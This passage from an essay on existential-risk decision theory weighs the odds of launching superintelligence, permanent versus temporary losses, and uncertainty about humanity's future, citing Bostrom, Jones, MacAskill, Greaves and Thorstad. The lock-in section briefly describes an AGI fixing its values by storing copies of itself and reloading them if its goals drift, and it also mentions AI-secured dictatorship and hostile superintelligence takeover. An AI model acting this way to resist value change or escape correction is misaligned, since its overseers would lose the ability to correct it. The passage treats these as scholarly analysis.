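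In one of Gan's plans, the company works only on safety at first and then follows the normal course of development. Because the available computing power keeps growing, the company can later develop AI at the original pace with a smaller share of it and use the rest for more safety research. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from the service over five years.

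On these figures, a year's delay is easily worthwhile even for people who care only about their own survival. If 2.5% of them die during the year, their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch still rises from 25% to about 90%, assuming a catastrophe would kill everyone. But the figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. If safety research proved much less productive, the same delay would achieve far less.

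### Economic growth as a danger and a defence

Economists have studied the same choice without assuming a single launch decision. In Jones's models, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner can stop at any point and keep the wealth already gained.

A simple version shows why the answer depends so much on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Let $g$ be the growth rate, $\delta$ the yearly risk of extinction from AI, and $u(c)$ the utility of a year at consumption level $c$. After $T$ years, people are still alive with probability $e^{-\delta T}$ and consume $e^{gT}$ times as much as at the start. If the future after stopping is very long, the planner should stop when

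$$\frac{g\,c\,u'(c)}{u(c)} = \delta$$

The left-hand side is the proportional gain in utility from one more year of growth, and the right-hand side is the risk of losing everything in that year.

Suppose growth is 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year, and people at first value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility, $u(c) = 6 + \ln c$, so the planner stops when $u(c)$ reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk is 33%. This is in line with Jones's finding that a one-in-three chance of extinction can be acceptable.

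If relative risk aversion is 2 instead, utility is $7 - 1/c$. The planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4.4%. Utility starts at 6 and can never rise above 7, so no amount of wealth could justify a total risk above one in seven.

As Bostrom notes, Jones finds that people can accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. If AI doubled everyone's life expectancy, it would justify a risk of up to 50% on a person-affecting standard, even if nobody became richer. On an impersonal standard, the gain would be much smaller if longer lives only replaced new births.

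Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) gives a reason to favour faster growth even if only humanity's long-run survival matters. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and become willing to spend more on safety. In Bostrom's summary, the model suggests that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to protect itself well. Faster growth could then improve the chance of long-run survival by shortening this period, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

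If the dangerous period lasted 200 years at a risk of 0.2% a year, humanity would have about a 67% chance of surviving it. If faster growth halved the period to 100 years but raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the chance would rise to 74%. Faster growth would make no difference if it doubled the yearly risk to 0.4%, and it would do harm if it raised the risk any further.

Whether faster progress reduces the total danger depends on whether danger builds up with time or comes with each new discovery. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this distinction in a 2026 paper, which Gan uses to compare rules for AI companies. Nuclear weapons threaten humanity for as long as they exist, so reaching a safer world sooner reduces the total danger from them. But if each new invention carries a fixed risk, making the same inventions faster brings the risk forward without reducing it. Slowing down wouldn't reduce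 that risk either, unless people used the extra time to make the inventions safer.

The argument for growth also works only if the dangerous period eventually ends. If richer societies kept inventing new dangers as fast as they learned to control old ones, no rate of growth would make them safe. The argument also supports growth in general, not necessarily the fastest possible development of one dangerous technology. A sudden advance in AI might bring its risks before people had time to spend their new wealth on protection.

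### The people and wishes left out

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper ignores everyone not yet born. He thinks the person-affecting standard gives Bostrom an easy defence against charges of recklessness, because Bostrom can say he was only working out what the standard implies. But Haggstrom argues that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first and leave the impersonal one for later.

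In Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, an interviewer told Bostrom that extinction, unlike ordinary death, would also mean that no more people were born. Bostrom answered that he had been very concerned with that, but that his paper was about what would be best for people who already exist. The paper states that its results do not support any particular policy on their own.

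This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it means nobody can use the result alone to decide on a launch. Even partial concern for later generations makes a large difference. Take the example in which a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, and suppose the background risk to humanity is 0.1% a year. If the lives of people now alive account for half the value of success and those of later generations for the other half, the best wait rises from about 9 years to 16, and the acceptable risk falls from 19% to 9%. If the lives of people now alive account for only a tenth, the best wait is about 30 years and the acceptable risk about 2%.

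Haggstrom also complains that the models count people's well-being but ignore most of what those people want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Many existing people want humanity to outlive them, so a standard that counts only existing people could still give weight to humanity's survival.

Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as 1,000 extra years of their own life, and humanity is safe if nobody launches. Refusing is then worth 1,040 years to them and a successful launch is worth 2,400, so they should accept a risk of up to 57%. If they value humanity's survival as much as 10,000 years of their own life, the limit is 12%. To refuse even a 1% risk on these grounds, they would have to value humanity's survival at more than 130,000 years of their own life, or doubt that the longer life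 would be worth having.

Bostrom thinks people's concerns for one another roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. The wish for humanity to continue has no such counterpart, because humanity's end would save nobody.

Haggstrom's third objection is that people should have a say. Patients choose surgery for themselves, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who would rather wait. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first, though he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Supporters of an early launch can answer that a delay also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, such as patients who will die before a cure arrives. That is a reason to want a vote too, but it doesn't justify a company or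 government launching without one.

### Killing some people so that others can live longer

A launch with a 97% risk gives each person a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years, or 42 years on average. That is slightly more than the 40 years they would have otherwise. But killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would produce the same average. Bostrom accepts that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. Almost everyone would find such killing monstrous, so critics conclude that the gamble is too.

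The gamble looks even worse to anyone who cares about later generations. If 97% of people died for certain, about 240 million would survive and could have descendants, whereas the gamble carries a 97% chance that nobody survives. The same problem appears in less extreme forms in the timing model, where launching at a 19% risk has the same effect on average lifespan as killing 19% of the people alive at the time and giving the rest long lives.

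One reply is that killing chosen victims differs morally from accepting a danger that everyone shares. Choosing the victims at random would give everyone the same chance beforehand, but some people would still die while others lived enormously long lives. Under the gamble, everyone shares the same fate. Some people would prefer the gamble because it is more equal, but others would think it absurd to choose likely extinction over the survival of millions for that reason.

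Defenders can also say that the 97% figure concerns only whether a launch raises life expectancy, not whether it is morally acceptable. That answers the charge that they favour mass killing. But if equality, consent and the difference between killing and taking risks can rule out mass killing as a way of raising life expectancy, they might rule out a launch as well. The objection therefore shows that a rise in average lifespan isn't enough to justify a launch, though it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

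### Longer lives without superintelligence

The case for launching superintelligence also assumes that people will otherwise keep dying at about the ages they do now. Ordinary medical research, or AI that is much less powerful and dangerous, might slow ageing instead. Existing people would then lose far less if no one launched superintelligence.

Bostrom agrees that slowing ageing could justify a long delay in launching superintelligence. In his example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Their risk of dying during a 50-year wait would then be about the same as their risk over less than 10 years today. They would benefit even before the treatment arrived, because they could already expect to be alive for a later launch.

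Even a smaller improvement in medicine would justify a longer wait. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, medicine that doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years would lengthen the best wait from about 9 years to 15 and lower the acceptable risk to 10%. If medicine raised it to 400 years, the best wait would be 32 years and the acceptable risk 1.7%.

When Bostrom adds a sudden fall in death rates to his more complicated model, the best pauses become longer, but usually not dramatically. This is partly because most safety progress comes soon after the system exists, and because the 3% discount rate gives people a strong reason not to wait even when they are in little danger of dying. With a discount rate of 1.5%, some pauses become much longer.

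Critics object that he never estimates how likely such medical advances are. In the simple model, if refusing to launch left a 10% chance that medicine would give everyone 1,400 years anyway, and otherwise they would have 40, refusing would be worth 176 years on average. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never would fall only from 97% to 87%, but a 50% chance of medical success would cut it roughly in half, to 49%.

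## How to tell whether a loss is permanent

Living people would lose much less by refusing superintelligence if medicine later gave them longer lives anyway. Later events can make up for many losses in the same way, and over a long horizon, avoiding such losses justifies very little existential risk. An agent considering a dangerous gamble therefore needs to know whether the world would recover if the agent refused it.

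### What makes a loss last

To judge whether a loss is permanent, it helps to ask whether later people would want to undo it, whether they could, and whether the same harm would have happened even if the agent had taken the gamble and survived.

A loss is permanent if no one will ever be both willing and able to undo it. People usually rebuild a bombed city, because they want it back and know how to build. They can't bring back an extinct species, however much they miss it. If a regime has taught everyone to love it, people may leave it in place even when they have the power to remove it.

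The break-even risk is lower if the harm might happen even when the agent survives the gamble, because surviving is then worth less relative to refusing. Suppose a tyranny would permanently halve the value of a future otherwise worth 100. It is certain to arise if the agent refuses the gamble, and 80% likely to arise if the agent gambles and survives. Refusing then leads to a future worth 50, and surviving the gamble leads to one worth 60 on average. The break-even risk is 1 − 50/60, or about 17%, compared with 50% if surviving the gamble were sure to prevent the tyranny.

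MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn similar questions into a product of three factors. Suppose an event brings about some state of affairs that lasts $T$ years. Without the event, the state would have lasted $\Delta T$ years less, and the total value of the world would have differed by $\Delta V$. Then

$$\Delta V = \underbrace{\frac{\Delta V}{\Delta T}}_{\text{significance}} \times \underbrace{T}_{\text{persistence}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\Delta T}{T}}_{\text{contingency}}$$

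Significance is the average value that the state adds or removes per year. Persistence is how long the state lasts, which depends on whether later people want to end it and are able to. Contingency is the share of that time that is due to the event.

For example, suppose that refusing a gamble leads to a tyranny that destroys 30% of each year's value for a million years. If the agent had taken the gamble and survived, the same tyranny would have arisen later and lasted 900,000 years. The contingency is only 10%, so refusing loses 0.3 × 1,000,000 × 0.1, or 30,000 years' worth of value. Ignoring contingency would make the estimated loss ten times too high.

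When nobody knows how long the state will last, its expected duration replaces $T$. A tyranny with a 1% chance of lasting a million years and a 99% chance of lasting 30 has an expected duration of about 10,030 years, nearly all of which comes from the unlikely case. MacAskill and colleagues also point out that averaging each factor separately and multiplying the averages can give the wrong answer. Suppose a tyranny is equally likely to be mild and short, destroying 10% of value for 100 years, or harsh and long, destroying 90% for 10,000 years. The expected loss is about 4,500 years' worth of value. Multiplying the average harshness by the average length gives only about 2,500, which is too low because the harsher tyranny also lasts longer.

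### Delays that never end

Refusing a technology often delays everything it makes possible. The lost years cannot be recovered, but Bostrom's argument about delay implies that they are a small part of a long future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord works out how much they are worth.

He draws humanity's future as a curve whose height is the value of each year and whose area is the value of the whole. Bringing progress forward shifts the curve to the left, and delaying it shifts the curve to the right. Let $v_0$ be the value of a year today and $v_\tau$ the value of a year at the end of humanity's future. If the date of the end is fixed, a delay of $\delta$ years loses approximately

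$$(v_\tau - v_0)\,\delta$$

In effect, humanity spends $\delta$ more years at today's level and $\delta$ fewer at the final one, however long the future lasts.

Suppose the value of a year soon rises from 1 to 10 and stays there for a million years. Delaying that rise by a century loses 900 units out of about 10 million, so avoiding the delay justifies an existential risk of about 0.009%. If refusing the risk instead made every year 1% less valuable, the loss would be 100,000 units, and avoiding it would justify a risk of 1%.

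The result changes if the timing of extinction depends on humanity's own progress. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the example of a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. Delaying progress by a century would then delay extinction by a century. Humanity would gain a hundred years at today's level and lose nothing later, so the refusal would make the future slightly better.

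A refusal causes a permanent loss only if it lowers the level humanity reaches, not just the speed at which humanity gets there. Ord suggests calling a change "lasting" if it continues for at least a tenth of humanity's future, though he admits any cut-off is arbitrary. He also warns that many improvements that seem lasting would have come later anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so if one people had declined to take it up, they would only have delayed it. The phonetic alphabet appeared just once, so we can be less confident that somebody else would have invented it.

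Permanent stagnation, one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe, is less likely than it sounds, because a generation that turns down a technology doesn't bind its successors. For the refusal to last a million years, about 40,000 generations would each have to refuse as well. That could happen if they had lost the ability to develop the technology, or if some power stopped them from trying.

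### Collapse and mass death

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* explains that Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. If the surviving 1% eventually rebuild civilisation, the first war leaves most of humanity's future intact.

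On today's numbers, the survivors would be about 80 million people. If they increased by 0.5% a year, they would return to eight billion after a little over 900 years. Even if the world were worth nothing until then, the loss would be less than 0.1% of a million-year future. But the argument assumes that the survivors can recover. Greaves lists a catastrophe in which they can't, where a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level and an advanced civilisation never appears again.

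Past disasters give some reason to expect humanity to recover from a loss, even one that can be permanent for a particular society. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people within a few years, and the population took roughly two centuries to return to its earlier size. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people to some tens of thousands after the western empire fell, and it didn't pass a million again until the twentieth century. Other cities had outgrown it long before that, so the world recovered sooner than Rome did. After 1492, disease and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas. The two continents now have far more people than they did in 1492, but many of their peoples, states and languages are gone for good.

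None of these cases is close to the loss of 99% of people everywhere. Each society that collapsed had neighbours who kept its knowledge or developed their own, and a worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbours. Survivors would also lack the coal and oil that was easiest to reach, because earlier generations had burned it, though they would inherit libraries and a great deal of refined metal. The sample is also small. Even if ten comparable societies had collapsed and all had recovered, the true chance of failing to recover could be about a quarter, since at that rate ten recoveries in a row would still happen about one time in twenty.

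Selection also biases the historical record. If an earlier collapse had ended humanity, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors' records can contain only recoveries. The evidence is good enough to treat an ordinary war or depression as a temporary loss, but not to tell whether a worldwide collapse would have a 1% or a 20% chance of permanent failure.

### Tyranny

People who want change under a tyranny lack the power to bring it about, so how long the tyranny lasts depends on what keeps its rulers in control. The Nazis promised an empire that would last a thousand years, but their regime fell after twelve years. The Soviet Union lasted about seventy years.

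The economist Bryan Caplan, whose 2008 work Greaves cites, argues that a tyranny ruling the whole world might last much longer than past ones. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. Soviet leaders could see that the West was richer, and some lost faith in their own system. A world government would have no foreign enemies or richer neighbours, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Its rulers would still die, and their successors would still fight over power, but better surveillance or much longer lives for the rulers might weaken these threats to the regime too.

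No tyranny has ever ruled the world, so the argument about whether one would be permanent rests on causes rather than past cases. Existing records of tyrannies are also too short to show permanence. To last 100,000 years on average, a tenth of a million-year future, a tyranny can have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of collapsing each year. If historians found ten tyrannies that had each survived for 70 years, those 700 years without a collapse would still be compatible with a 0.43% chance of collapse each year. A tyranny with that chance would last about 230 years on average, which is a temporary loss on a million-year horizon.

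People living under a tyranny can't easily tell whether it is permanent either. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used advanced AI to make itself impossible to remove. Its subjects organise a resistance and go on hoping for generations. If they eventually discover the truth, they are learning of a loss that happened when the dictatorship took over. People can just as easily make the opposite mistake, because a regime that looks unshakeable might fall within a decade.

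An agent doesn't need certainty to treat a loss as permanent, though. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown and otherwise lasts until humanity goes extinct. If the dictatorship destroys 90% of the value of the future while it lasts, and an overthrow would come early enough to restore nearly all of that value, the expected loss falls only from 90% to about 89%. Such a small chance of escape shouldn't much reduce the risk that someone would accept to prevent the takeover.

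### Values that nobody wants to change

A loss may also last because later people approve of it. Lock-in is any state that the world is extremely unlikely to leave. *What is lock-in* includes a definition from the physicist Jess Riedel, in which the values of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) are locked in if they never change and the AGI runs the world's single highest authority.

In the past, values have changed partly because people die and their children don't copy their values exactly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI could remove this source of change, because it would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. MacAskill and Assadi draw on that work in *Beyond Existential Risk* to explain how a digital agent could keep its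 values from changing. It can store exact copies of itself in many places and, if it suspects that its goals have drifted, load an old copy and compare.

This argument is about what would be technically possible. Lock-in would also require somebody to gain enough control to impose one set of values on the world, and to want to fix them forever. The evidence is thin even on the technical question, since nobody has tested such an institution. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI might make this the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case. In *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that he had no detailed technical report to support it. He cited informal notes by Riedel, whose later report with Finnveden and Shulman fills part of that gap.

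It is also hard to tell when fixed values are a loss. If people a thousand years from now reject some of today's values, they may have learned something, or a government may have prevented them from hearing the other side. Their approval of their own values doesn't show which happened. A better sign is whether they could still change their minds, for instance by reading arguments against their views and acting on them. People today who treat every departure from their values as a permanent loss would greatly overstate how much risk is worth taking to prevent it.

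### Lost resources and missed chances

A permanent loss can still be a small part of the future's value. An extinct species or a burned painting is lost for as long as humanity lasts, and Ord counts saving such things as a truly lasting benefit because nobody else can provide it later. But if the loss lowers the value of every year by one part in 10,000, preventing it justifies an existential risk of only 0.01%. Other irreversible losses could be much larger. Greaves's list of catastrophes includes extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support but doesn't bring extinction any closer.

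The resources of other star systems might also be lost for good. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that whoever first holds a star system could defend it even against a much stronger attacker. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets light-years away, while defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If so, the first division of space between groups could last indefinitely. If refusing a technology let a rival claim a fifth of all reachable resources and the rival used them half as well, the permanent loss would be 10%. If attackers had the advantage, the division might be only temporary.

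Agents also face chances that seem unlikely to return, such as a moment when every major power is willing to sign a treaty. People easily confuse their own lifetime with humanity's when judging these chances. If similar conditions came about once every 10,000 years on average, a missed chance would be gone forever for everyone alive, but the expected wait for another would be only 1% of a million-year future. A chance is unique only if missing it permanently changes the conditions. In Ord's terms, preventing the only opportunity to correct a harm is a lasting loss, because the harm then continues at every later time.

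Governments can sometimes make a loss temporary by design. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should lapse unless governments renew them, and that governments should agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Such time limits can greatly reduce the existential risk worth accepting to avoid a loss. Avoiding a treaty that halved the value of the future forever would justify a 50% risk. If the treaty were certain to lapse after 30 years, and the world then recovered, avoiding it would justify a risk of only 0.0015% on a million-year horizon. But the lapse is hard to guarantee, because a government that benefits from the treaty may abolish the clause that ends it.

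### The view that most effects fade

Much of history supports sceptics who expect the effects of everything short of extinction to fade. The major religions are among the most durable human institutions, but two thousand years is only 0.2% of a million years.

Ord allows for this by letting an effect shrink over time. Suppose a refusal makes the world 30% worse at first, and half of the remaining loss disappears every century. The loss never quite reaches zero, but it still counts as temporary because it adds up to only about 43 years' worth of value. On a million-year horizon, avoiding it justifies a risk of 0.004%.

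Other effects last but have no predictable direction. Greaves gives the example of helping somebody across the road. The delay might change which people meet and which children they have, and one of those children might become a dictator a century later. Not helping could also have this result. Since nobody can tell which choice is more likely to lead to a dictator, the possibility is no reason to prefer either. Showing that refusing would cause a permanent loss requires evidence that refusing makes the loss *more* likely and that the loss would last.

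MacAskill and Assadi answer the sceptics by appealing to lock-in, which they consider "reasonably likely" this century. They argue that an event that couldn't last on its own can still have a permanent effect through what it leads to. A dictator might secure power for ten years, use that time to find ways of keeping it for another twenty, and then obtain AGI and hold power indefinitely.

On this account, whether an effect becomes permanent depends on whether lock-in arrives before the effect has faded. Suppose lock-in has a constant yearly chance $\lambda$ of happening, and the effect has a constant yearly chance $\mu$ of disappearing. The chance that lock-in comes first is roughly

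$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}$$

If the effect lasts a century on average, $\mu$ is 1%. A 0.5% yearly chance of lock-in, or about 39% over a century, then gives the effect a one-in-three chance of becoming permanent. If the yearly chance of lock-in is only 0.01%, the figure falls to 1%. (Both figures assume that lock-in would preserve this particular effect, which it might not.)

So the historical record can't settle the dispute. It strongly supports the sceptics about a world in which rulers die and rivals conquer them, but MacAskill and Assadi predict that these conditions will end. Their claim that lock-in is at least as likely as extinction is a judgment, not a result derived from data. Anyone who thinks lock-in is much less likely than they do should also think that refusing is much less likely to cause a permanent loss.

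### Deciding when permanence is uncertain

In practice, an agent usually has only a probability that a loss is permanent. Suppose that refusing would halve the value of every year until the world recovers. There is a 5% chance that the world never recovers, and otherwise it recovers fully after 200 years. With a horizon of a million years, the break-even risk is

$$0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.5 \times \frac{200}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2.5\% + 0.0095\%$$

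or about 2.5%, nearly all of it from the permanent case. With other probabilities of permanence, the result is as follows:

| Chance that the loss is permanent | Break-even risk | Share due to the permanent case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 83% |
| 1% | 0.51% | 98% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 10% | 99.9% |

This gives advocates of a dangerous option a strong incentive to exaggerate how permanent the loss would be. Suppose they want to justify an option that carries a 10% risk of extinction. If they put the chance of permanence at 5%, they have to argue that recovery, if it comes, would take about 158,000 years, which few people will believe. Raising the chance of permanence to 20% would justify the risk just as well, and critics will find it hard to prove that 20% is wrong. Advocates may exaggerate without being dishonest, because people who dread an outcome find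 it easy to imagine that it would never end.

Opponents of the option have the same incentive, since they can claim that success would bring its own permanent harm, such as a tyranny with better technology. If surviving the gamble also carried a 5% chance of permanently halving the value of the future, the break-even risk would fall from 2.5% to about 0.01%, because the two permanent losses would cancel out and leave only the 200 years of recovery. An agent who considers permanent losses on only one side can therefore misjudge the break-even risk by a factor of about 250.

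Anyone who calls a loss permanent should at least name what would prevent recovery and explain why it would keep doing so for the whole time horizon. Describing how terrible a defeat would be isn't enough, because that addresses the size of the loss but not how long it would last. For example, "the enemy would win" is weaker evidence of permanence than "the enemy would control every computer on which a resistance could communicate, and could maintain that control after its leaders died".

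It also helps to estimate the chance of each stage separately. For a dictator like the one in MacAskill and Assadi's example, someone might give a 50% chance of keeping power for ten years, then a 40% chance of keeping it for another twenty, and then a 25% chance of obtaining AGI and using it to rule forever. Multiplied together, these give 5%. Critics can then challenge a particular stage instead of arguing about the word "permanent". But this method can make the estimate too low, because an analyst who divides one route into many stages may forget other routes to the same result.

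The agent can also check how past predictions of permanence turned out. If earlier regimes expected to last forever but fell within decades, anyone who claims that a new one would be permanent needs to explain what has changed. The agent should also ask people who gain nothing from the decision what harm could come from acting and from refusing.

Supporters of taking a larger risk need more evidence that the loss could be permanent. To justify a 10% risk in this example, they have to show that the loss has a one-in-five chance of being permanent, and a record of many recoveries from similar losses could refute them. To justify a 0.1% risk, they have to show a chance of only about 0.18%. Ruling that out from the record alone would take around 1,700 comparable losses, all followed by recoveries.

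## Uncertainty about the risk and about how long the future will last

An agent who knows whether a loss is permanent still needs to know the probability that the gamble ends in catastrophe and the length of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. Nobody knows either number, and putting a single best guess for each into the formula can give a break-even risk that is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

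### Background risk and the expected horizon

Humanity faces other dangers whether or not the agent gambles. Suppose they add up to a constant background risk of $h$ a year. The chance of surviving $t$ years is then $e^{-ht}$, and the expected horizon is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{1}{h}$$

The *Stern Review*, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, used a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which gives an expected horizon of 1,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that if that rate never changes, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years.

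With a horizon of 1,000 years, even a loss from which the world recovers can be close to permanent in effect. Suppose that refusing a gamble would make the world worthless for $n$ years, after which it would recover fully. If the background risk stays the same throughout, the refusal destroys a fraction $1-e^{-hn}$ of the expected future, and this fraction is also the break-even risk. (The simpler formula $gn/T$ gives 30% for a 300-year setback at 0.1% a year. The exact answer is 26%, because humanity might have died out during those 300 years anyway.)

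| Background risk per year | Expected horizon | Break-even risk for avoiding a 300-year setback |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 26% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 3% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.03% |

People who agree completely about a war and its aftermath can still disagree about whether winning it is worth risking human extinction, because they disagree about how long humanity would otherwise last.

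The table assumes that the setback doesn't change the background risk. If the danger came entirely from advanced technology, and the setback took that technology away for 300 years, humanity could still expect another 1,000 years after that and would lose almost nothing. If the setback made war more likely, the loss would be larger than the table shows.

### When the background risk is uncertain

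Suppose an agent thinks the background risk is equally likely to be 1% a year or one in a million. It is tempting to average the two rates, which gives about 0.5% a year and a horizon of 200 years. But the agent should average the horizons:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 100 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 500{,}000 \text{ years}$$

Nearly all of the expected future lies in the safer case. The 300-year setback reduces the expected future by about 198 years out of 500,000, so avoiding it justifies a risk of only 0.04%. Using the averaged rate would wrongly put that figure at 78%.

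The safer case largely determines the expected horizon even when it is unlikely. If the agent gives it a probability of only 1%, the expected horizon is still about 10,000 years, and the break-even risk for avoiding the setback is about 1%. Someone who is 99% sure that humanity will die out within a few centuries should therefore accept far less existential risk than that belief alone suggests.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this reasoning to real estimates. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the *Stern Review* exaggerated the risk at least tenfold. If Stern's annual risk of 0.1% and Ng's of 0.01% are equally credible, the expected horizon is 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of 0.018%, much closer to Ng's estimate than to Stern's, would give the same horizon.

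The same essay also argues that many dangers don't recur every year. An asteroid could strike in any century, but the arrival of superintelligence might be a danger humanity faces only once. A 10% danger that comes once leaves humanity a 90% chance of surviving the next ten centuries. If it comes every century, the chance is 35%. Some supposed dangers may not exist, because the technology behind them may be impossible. For these reasons, the essay considers it reasonable to put the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. If long-term survival meant a billion years, a 5% chance of it alone would give an expected horizon of 50 million years.

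### Why pessimism can make the future less worth protecting

Many people who want to reduce existential risk think it is already very high. Ord, for instance, puts it at one in six for this century. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that such pessimism weakens the case for reducing the risk.

His Simple Model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value $v$ and the same risk of extinction $r$. The expected value of the future is then

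$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

If $r$ is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. If $r$ is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If someone removes a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and leaves all later risks unchanged, the chance of getting through the century rises by $fr$. Getting through it is worth $v/r$, counting the century itself and everything after it, so the action is worth $fr \times v/r = fv$, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth just one extra century, because the next century is as dangerous as before.

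The argument also applies to people considering taking a risk. If the future is worth four centuries, avoiding a loss of 30 years' worth of utility justifies an extra one-off risk of 0.3/4, or 7.5%. If it is worth 999 centuries, the same benefit justifies only 0.03%. A pessimist should therefore accept much more existential risk than an optimist in return for temporary benefits. The background risk makes no difference when the benefit is avoiding a permanent loss of a fixed share of the future's value.

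As in Binder's model, a pessimist also has a strong reason to gamble on anything that would end the danger. Permanently cutting the risk from 20% to 0.1% a century would justify a 99.6% chance of immediate extinction.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model that might restore the pessimist's case for reducing risk. If each century is better than the last, survival is worth more, but this raises the value of reducing risk most for the optimist. When value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth $0.5v$ at a 20% risk and $50v$ at 0.2%. When value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth $4.5v$ and almost $50{,}000v$. If the risk is instead lowered in every future century, starting from 20%, a cut of a tenth is worth about $0.56v$, and even a cut of nine tenths is worth only $45v$.

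### The time of perils

One change does make a large difference. Perhaps the risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous stage the time of perils. If it lasts $N$ centuries at a risk of $r$ each, and the risk afterwards is $r_l$, the future is worth

$$V = \left(1-(1-r)^N\right)\frac{1-r}{r}v + (1-r)^N\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}v$$

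With $r$ at 20% and $r_l$ at 0.1%, the results are:

| Length of the dangerous period | Expected value of the future | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Risk worth taking to avoid losing 30 years' worth of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 641 centuries | 16 centuries | 0.05% |
| 5 centuries | 330 centuries | 8.3 centuries | 0.09% |
| 10 centuries | 111 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 0.3% |
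| 20 centuries | 15 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 1.9% |
| 50 centuries | 4 centuries | 0.1 centuries | 7.5% |

Thorstad compares this to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life will follow, the person should do a great deal to survive the weekend. If it lasts a year, survival is so unlikely that the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

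A short time of perils usually favours caution, but it may not when refusing a gamble would prolong the danger. Suppose the dangerous period would last five centuries, and refusing would add another, cutting the expected future from 330 centuries to 265. Avoiding that loss of about 20% could justify a 20% risk, whereas avoiding 30 years of ordinary misery would justify less than 0.1%. A delay that prolongs the danger therefore has to count as a nearly permanent loss.

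Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they give too few details. Uniting the world's nations, for example, would make decision-makers care about everybody instead of only their own citizens. But several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so their decision-makers would value safety at most twenty times as much as they do now. Thorstad thinks the pessimist needs a much larger change.

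He considers Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will buy more safety one of the best available. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists fear new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. And countries may spend too little on safety because they would prefer others to pay for it.

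Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at only about one in ten thousand this century. Thorstad sees little reason to expect a few colonists on Mars to survive a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth. Star systems many light years apart might be safe from each other, but he thinks settling them will take many millennia. He leaves open whether AI itself could end the danger.

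Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, replies in *x risk agnosticism* that Thorstad relies too heavily on one model. Chappell would divide his confidence among many models, including some in which humanity spreads across the stars sooner than Thorstad expects or a safe AI detects threats before they do harm. He doesn't claim that either is likely, but even a modest probability of a very long future is enough to give the future a high expected value.

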